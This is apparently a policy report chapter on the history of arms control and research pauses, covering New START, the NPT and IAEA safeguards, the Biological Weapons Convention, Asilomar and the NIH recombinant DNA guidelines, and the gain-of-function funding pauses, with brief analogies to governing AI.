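*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new treaty. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian daily Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

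Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) includes Trump's account that China responds by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he finds hard. However, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it negotiates.

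The two sides no longer exchange data, so their deployments since February are harder to establish. The quickest way to expand is uploading, which means adding stored warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began an uploading race, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. In late October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) was still arguing that the Trump administration would be right to upload, which suggests that the administration had not yet done so on a large scale. The United States tested an unarmed Minuteman missile the day before the Shenzhen summit, but New START had allowed such tests, and the US Air Force said it had scheduled this one years earlier.

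### Exit clauses, from battleships to missiles

Fifty years before SALT I, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set openly unequal ceilings on the battleships of five naval powers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Many Japanese officers resented being held to three fifths of the American and British tonnage. Japan demanded equality in the 1930s, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one party's notice ended the limits for all five two years later. During those two years, Japanese designers planned the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the permitted size.

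| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice to leave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice | Two years, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| SALT I | Five years | Six months, with reasons | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months, with reasons | The United States left in 2002 |
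| SALT II | To the end of 1985 | Six months, with reasons | Never in force; the United States exceeded it in 1986 |
| START I | 15 years, renewable | Six months, with reasons | Expired in 2009 |
| SORT | To the end of 2012 | Three months, no reason needed | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Three months, with reasons | Expired in 2026 |

A party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give reasons, but no court or commission reviews its decision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares withdrawal clauses in arms and environmental treaties and finds that they deal only with states that want to leave early, and that none defines a goal whose achievement would end the agreement.

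The expiry date seems to have mattered more. Of these American and Russian treaties, only the ABM Treaty had no end date, and only it ended by formal withdrawal. It lasted thirty years, longer than any of the others. A president had to announce publicly that the United States was leaving it, whereas the United States could let New START end by not answering Putin's offer.

A notice period also gives the other parties time to respond. Battleships took three years or more to build, so two years' warning let rivals start building before a newly begun Japanese ship was ready. New START's three months would give much less protection against a country that had warheads in storage and room for them on its missiles, which is one reason the treaty also limited non-deployed launchers.

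### Were parity and mutual vulnerability enough?

One of two common explanations for why the ceilings lasted so long is rough parity, which meant that neither side had to accept inferiority. The early history supports this. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers while it was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union signed SALT I eight years later, when it was level or ahead in launchers. Japan's departure from the Washington naval treaty and China's current reluctance to accept limits are also consistent with this explanation.

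Rough parity between the two arsenals did not prevent the limits from lapsing. The arsenals were roughly equal when Reagan exceeded the SALT II limits in 1986. Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420 in the last figures they exchanged, in September 2022, yet Russia suspended New START within six months. Parity seems to have made it easier for the two governments to agree on limits without giving either much reason to keep them.

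The other explanation is mutual vulnerability, meaning that either side could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. In the earlier model this keeps V, the lasting payoff from a breakout, low, because a few hundred extra warheads would not let either side win a nuclear war. The State Department reasoned similarly in January 2023, when, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, it considered any Russian excess over the limit in 2022 too small to be militarily significant. Developers who believe that a short lead in AI could become permanent cannot assume that a rival's small advantage is harmless.

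Mutual vulnerability alone did not stop the build-up of the 1970s, when both sides added warheads they hardly needed, but it helps to explain why the later lapses did so little immediate damage. After 1986 the two governments went on modernising their forces but also negotiated START I. After leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States built only a few dozen long-range interceptors. These were far too few to stop a Russian retaliation, so Russia could stay in START I without losing its deterrent. The damage began to show in 2018, when Putin unveiled several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. The Trump administration has since planned a much larger shield, called Golden Dome. If Russia came to believe that the shield would work, it would see a ceiling of 1,550 warheads as far riskier than it did in 2010.

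Neither explanation accounts for the timing of the lapses. The war in Afghanistan derailed SALT II's ratification and the war in Ukraine derailed New START's inspections, though neither war changed the nuclear balance. Much of the other damage came from concern about countries outside the agreements. Bush left the ABM Treaty over missiles that smaller states might acquire, and Trump let New START expire while calling for a treaty that would include China.

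## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

The ceilings on missiles and warheads bound two governments that already had the weapons, while two other treaties tried to keep weapons out of almost everybody's hands. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972, and about 190 states have joined each. The NPT obliges nearly all its members to admit inspectors, while the BWC has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that inspection powers have been vital to nuclear and chemical controls, and that their absence undermined the BWC. The two treaties also differ in other ways, which makes that conclusion harder to draw.

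### What the non-nuclear states received

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also place their nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs. In return, the treaty confirms their right to civilian nuclear power and promises them access to the technology. The five nuclear-weapon states agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for it.

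Many non-nuclear states accepted these lopsided terms, although Japan had left the naval treaty of 1922 over a much milder inequality. They cared less about matching the superpowers than about keeping the bomb from their neighbours, and a treaty that bound their neighbours as well as themselves did that. Several also had American protection and saw less need for weapons of their own.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In May 1995 they made it permanent without a vote. The nuclear-weapon states accepted a set of disarmament goals, including the test ban, and the conference adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which still does not exist. In theory, cooperation breaks down when it has a known end date, and the permanent extension removed that date. But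 the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which had been their best source of leverage.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of its material, much as a bank does of its cash, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA. About once a year the operator takes stock of everything on site, and inspectors check the results with measurements of their own. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

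MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If the inspectors find 109.2 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg, and they have to judge whether somebody removed it or the instruments were slightly off.

Accounting is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. Between visits, seals and cameras record whether anyone has moved them. Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kg. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years, they must set the alarm at an apparent loss of about 130 kg.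 A government that took 8 kg would then trigger it only about 6 percent of the time. The inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing only if the government took about 260 kg. Monthly balances could lower that figure to roughly 22 kg if the errors shrank in proportion to the amount handled. Inspectors at these plants therefore also depend on cameras and on monitors in the process lines. Few states without nuclear weapons have such plants.

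The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity." Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the term means the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For uranium, the agency counts only the isotope U-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. The significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent U-235, and 75 kg in uranium with a lower share.

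These numbers are open to challenge. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore notes that if the IAEA used that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra visits. He thinks the system arguably has a gap if a state can make a bomb from less than the official amount.

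The timing of inspections depends on how quickly each material could become a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every secret workshop it needs, has practised with substitute metals, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the time it would then take to convert the material.

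| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure oxides | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

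The detection goals are meant to ensure that inspectors discover a diversion while other governments still have time to respond. They do this reasonably well for reactor fuel but not for bomb-grade metal, because a well-prepared state could finish the conversion in ten days and the next inspection might be three weeks away. Even prompt discovery would leave other governments very little time to respond.

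Safeguards also have legal gaps. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states offer the IAEA a list of plants to choose from, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of particular items. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, even a state with a comprehensive agreement may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the agreement does not forbid, such as powering a submarine, if it first notifies the agency and makes an arrangement with it.

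### Controls on the suppliers

Governments also limit proliferation by controlling nuclear exports. The NPT forbids its members from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or the specialised equipment to process it, unless safeguards will cover the material. A group of exporting countries met in 1971, chaired by the Swiss scientist Claude Zangger, to agree how to apply this rule. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards.

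In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France even though it had not yet joined the NPT. The group's guidelines, public since 1978, now also cover goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as certain machine tools. The group has no inspectors and no treaty, so each government licenses its own exporters.

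Some buyers have evaded these controls. From the 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in countries with weak export checks. Still, having to smuggle parts slows a state down and leaves purchases that intelligence services can trace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds the same reasoning in proposals to control the supply of advanced AI chips.

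### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors outside Baghdad about twice a year. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors whom the UN Security Council had given much wider powers found that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at the same research complex. The IAEA's records of Iraq's nuclear material had balanced because the secret programme relied mostly on material Iraq had never declared. In August 1990 Iraq had also begun a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to build a weapon before anyone could respond, but the war stopped this effort.

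The discovery led the IAEA to work, from 1993, on ways to check that a state's declaration was complete. Until then, inspectors had concentrated on whether it was correct. This work led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement under which a state gives more information, for instance about its uranium mines, and opens more locations to inspectors. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because enrichment and reprocessing leave tiny particles whose isotopes show what a plant has been making. By 2024, 137 states had such a protocol in force, but the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

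In 1992 North Korea told its first IAEA inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but within months the samples they took indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed over American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

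Other governments thus had more than a decade of warning, but they did not stop the programme. Timely detection is useful only to those who have an acceptable response ready, and these governments had none. An attack could have started a war that devastated Seoul, and China would not support sanctions severe enough to threaten the regime.

The first public warning about Iran came from outside the inspection system. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and inspectors then established that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015 under which Iran limited its programme and accepted much closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran complied for a while, then began to exceed the deal's limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol.

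Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium very closely. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board, estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also gives a figure of about ten weapons, if Iran enriched the material further.

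The board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

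Iran agreed in September 2025 on steps to resume inspections but ended the agreement that November. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran says the attacks have made normal safeguards legally untenable, while the IAEA replies that a state can never suspend them. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reports that inspectors saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026. Later that month, the head of an Iranian parliamentary committee told RIA Novosti that several bills on leaving the NPT were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among the country's powerful circles.

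The bombing wrecked the enrichment plants inspectors knew about and may have delayed an Iranian weapon by years. It also left the agency unable to locate material it had recently measured almost to the kilogram. Iran had no right to shut inspectors out, but the episode gives other states a reason to wonder whether declaring a plant makes it a target.

### Nine nuclear powers and a third failed conference

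In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Nine have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea is the only state to have built a bomb after promising in the treaty not to. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then spent about two years checking its records against the remaining material.

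Kennedy's figure is a poor measure of what the NPT achieved, since he was guessing how many states that could build a bomb, or soon would be able to, might choose to do so. Many had other reasons not to. Sweden was already losing interest in its bomb project when the treaty opened, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on its protection, to give up secret weapons work. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. On that view, the treaty succeeded because of the two superpowers, which had leverage over most of the states that might have built a bomb. Safeguards still helped them, since it is easier to talk a government out of a bomb when inspectors can show that its neighbour is not building one.

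Members review the NPT about every five years. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that four weeks of talks in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure disastrous for the regime.

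In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) observes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was the proposed Middle East zone, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. He would prefer that such conferences not focus on regional disputes. His account may understate the disagreement in 2026, because Viet said that members also disagreed about other parts of the text. A failed conference does not change anyone's obligations, and the treaty has survived earlier failures. An Iranian withdrawal would damage the treaty far more than a failed conference does.

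### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The BWC bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire any "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose, it still covers engineered organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But the same flask of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme, and the treaty does not define what quantity is too large to be justified.

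A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. In 1986 the parties also agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In most years since, fewer than half have sent one in, and nobody checks the contents.

The negotiators accepted such a weak arrangement partly because many governments thought they were giving up little. In 1969, before there was a treaty, President Nixon ended the American programme after advisers told him that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Germs act slowly, and a change of wind can carry them back to the attacker.

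The Soviet leadership reached a different conclusion. It signed the BWC in 1972 and within about a year set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but secretly developed weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. By his account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of wartime production. The programme ran for about twenty years after the signing. Western governments learned its true scale only when a laboratory director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek followed him to the West in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted the programme and ordered it to stop. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign visitors, so outsiders cannot confirm that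 all the work ended.

An accident could have exposed the Soviet weapons program much earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly suspected a weapons plant and asked for an explanation, but American scientists disagreed about the evidence, and some found the Soviet account plausible. No independent team could investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed victims' families and plotted where each victim had been in the week of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran from the compound in the direction the wind blew on 2 April. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had caused the infections.

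After these revelations, BWC members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them, and it provided for investigations of alleged breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a careful cheat but would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own defensive research. The talks collapsed within months.

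In December 2022 the members agreed to set up a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention, including verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In late 2024 it nearly agreed on bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, but did not. It also missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, with members still in wide disagreement about verification. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

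The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened in 1993, also bans weapons by purpose, but it has an inspectorate in The Hague. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors watched the owners destroy them, and the United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Wasil and colleagues also describe challenge inspections, which a member can demand at twelve hours' notice and the accused state cannot refuse. No member is known to have demanded one. The inspectors have been far better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but continued to use chemical weapons.

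### Did inspection make the difference?

A direct comparison with the BWC makes the NPT look better than it should. The worst violator of the BWC was the Soviet Union, which the NPT allowed to have as many nuclear weapons as it wanted. NPT inspectors dealt with smaller states, many of which depended on a superpower for protection, and never had to stop a superpower from building a weapon it wanted.

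The Soviet Union also refused intrusive inspections on its territory until the late 1980s, so it probably would not have signed a germ-weapons treaty with inspectors in 1972. This fits the pattern Fearon described, in which states conclude strong agreements mainly where enforcement is already feasible. When a treaty has inspectors, that is partly a sign that the problem was easier to begin with.

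Nuclear material is easier to control than biological agents. A state needs large plants to produce it, and the amounts that matter are kilograms of substances rarely found outside the nuclear industry. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet. Biology has no equivalent either. Inventories are of little use for bacteria because twenty doublings turn a gram into a tonne, so even a test tube of anthrax would count as a significant quantity.

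Biology differs from the chemical and nuclear industries because its materials are dual-use and can also be grown from tiny starting quantities. Dual use alone does not explain the difference. Chemical plants make pesticides from some of the same ingredients as nerve gas, and reactors produce plutonium along with electricity, yet both industries admit inspectors.

The nuclear limit has held against a stronger temptation than the biological limit faced, which counts in the NPT's favour. A nuclear bomb can protect a government from invasion, whereas most states had little use for germ weapons and would probably have done without them even without a treaty. But alliances and American pressure may deserve much of the credit for the nuclear limit.

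Inspection had a clearer effect on how long disputes lasted. North Korea's false declaration stood for only months once inspectors could take samples, while the dispute over Sverdlovsk lasted thirteen years because nobody could visit the site. Inspectors may also be able to detect large biological programmes. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the test chambers and production lines convinced the visitors that the programme was offensive. Such visits in the 1970s might have exposed the Soviet programme, though they would probably have missed a small one.

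## Pauses on recombinant DNA and on dangerous virus experiments

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids work on germs for hostile purposes, but it does not specify which peaceful experiments are too dangerous. In 1974 a group of American biologists proposed their own limit on recombinant DNA, a technique barely a year old. Their pause lasted seven months and led to a system of safety rules that American laboratories still follow. Since 2012 scientists and governments have also repeatedly paused and resumed experiments that make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

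### What biologists feared in 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. A researcher cuts DNA with an enzyme that leaves short loose strands at the ends, and these stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. The researcher usually joins the fragment to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A bacterium that takes in the altered plasmid passes it on when it divides, so a flask of bacteria can soon hold billions of copies of a gene from another organism, such as a frog.

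The bacterium was nearly always *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful. Biologists worried that a laboratory worker might swallow an altered strain and spread it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed work with a monkey virus that carries tumour genes after a colleague warned that the genes might get into *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many scientists entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and did not take a microbiologist's usual precautions.

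In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They urged caution, but not a halt, in putting animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any harm. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

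According to the National Library of Medicine, everybody observed the pause. Time's *DOOMSDAY* identifies only one precedent for such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Scientists had little to gain by cheating in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and several leaders of the field had signed the letter. Academic biologists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would have exposed the breach.

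### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. It brought together 150 scientists by the National Library of Medicine's count, or 134 by Time's, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants wanted to resume the work under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, and should start strict and change as knowledge improved.

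The participants described four levels of containment. The lowest required workers to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. Even with these precautions, the participants ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of altered bacteria that could make harmful products. They also agreed to share safer strains freely, so that no laboratory would fall behind for lack of one.

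NIH issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment depended on how poorly the bacteria would survive if they escaped. EK1 was K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 strains had extra mutations, so that only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 strains had also passed feeding tests in animals.

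For experiments that put random fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*, the main requirements were as follows.

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacterial strain |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4, or P3 with a safer strain | EK2 in P4, EK3 in P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Fish, frogs and reptiles | P2 | EK2 |
| Most plants and insects | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

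Primate DNA needed the most containment because it was the most likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. A laboratory with less physical containment could compensate by using a weakened bacterium that was less likely to survive outside it. The volume of bacteria also mattered. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so about ten cells would survive a one-millilitre spill of a weakened strain rated EK2, and about 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill.

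No EK2 strain existed when the Asilomar participants proposed the idea. In December 1976, NIH certified the first one, which Roy Curtiss had built at the University of Alabama. It could not make its cell wall without a nutrient missing from the human gut. Because no strain was certified until then, some experiments stayed on hold for almost two years after the pause officially ended.

A biosafety committee at each university checked the laboratories and the researchers' training. NIH reviewed the proposed containment when it considered a grant, and a national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee dealt with difficult cases and recommended changes to the rules. NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, put recombinant DNA into the cells of two patients in Italy and Israel without his university committee's approval.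 He lost some of his NIH grants, even though he had treated the patients abroad.

### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

NIH had no such power over private companies, but it could ask them to follow the guidelines. In 1980 it set up a voluntary procedure that protected their trade secrets. Companies including Eli Lilly and Genentech asked permission to grow more than ten litres of bacteria, although no federal law required them to.

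The companies had several reasons to follow the guidelines. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, some much stricter than the guidelines, and a company that broke the voluntary rules would have strengthened the case for a law. The Food and Drug Administration, which had to approve any medicine the companies made, announced in December 1978 that it intended to require compliance. Many of the companies' scientists also worked at universities, where the rules were binding. And if a strain escaped, a company that had ignored the accepted standard would have had a poor defence in court.

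Some places did make the rules mandatory. The National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies.

Complying could set a team back. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene flew to a British military site at Porton Down to use a P4 laboratory, but its samples turned out to contain rat insulin. Genentech's team had meanwhile assembled an insulin gene from chemicals, a method that did not need such strict containment, and succeeded first. Nobody inspected company laboratories for NIH, so the belief that companies mostly complied rests on their own applications and on the lack of known breaches.

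### How the rules relaxed

Evidence on the feared harm came quickly. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 would not accidentally become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. In most tests the mice did not become infected, and the altered bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes are interrupted by stretches that do not code for protein. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so most animal genes would not work in bacteria.

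NIH lowered the containment levels in 1978 and again in 1980, and soon afterwards it exempted most work with K-12 from the guidelines. But researchers still need NIH's approval to give a germ resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it, if the germ is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. Such experiments are similar to the first type in the 1974 letter.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines after nearly fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending oversight from recombinant DNA to toxins and natural germs that cause human disease. Any institution that takes NIH money would have to follow the rules in all its work, whoever paid for it. The new rules would also add a tier of quicker local approvals for low-risk work, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). University committees could lower the containment for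 moderately dangerous germs without NIH approval, but NIH would have to approve the first such request for more dangerous ones. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

### The flu researchers' pause of 2012

In late 2011 two teams announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could gain that ability, and which mutations health officials should look out for. Critics feared that the virus would escape in an accident, or that somebody would use the published methods to make it.

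On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments to allow time for discussion. An American advisory board had asked the two teams to leave key details out of their papers, but it reversed its position, and both papers appeared in full. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, after a year, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published its new policies the following month.

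The government enforced those policies through federal funding, as NIH had in 1976. Under a March 2012 policy, agencies already had to review research that could make certain germs more harmful. As a last resort, they could classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). According to Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, the 2013 rules set new conditions for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. The rules pleased many people but left some advocates of tougher oversight unhappy. In September 2014 the government added duties for universities. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, federally funded scientists would have to alert their institutions to risky work with any of 15 pathogens.

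### American funding pauses since 2014

The White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more virulent less than a month after the September 2014 rules came out. Mistakes at federal laboratories that summer had shaken confidence. Workers had been at risk from live anthrax, and a sample of mild flu sent to another laboratory had contained H5N1. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had initially stopped 21 projects. NIH then made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

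The government ended the pause in December 2017. From then on, a federal panel had to weigh risks and benefits before the Department of Health and Human Services paid for work likely to create or use a more dangerous pandemic virus. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces the debate that led to these rules to the ferret experiments six years earlier. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years and did not publish its reasoning. After COVID-19, suspicion about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan led to demands for more oversight.

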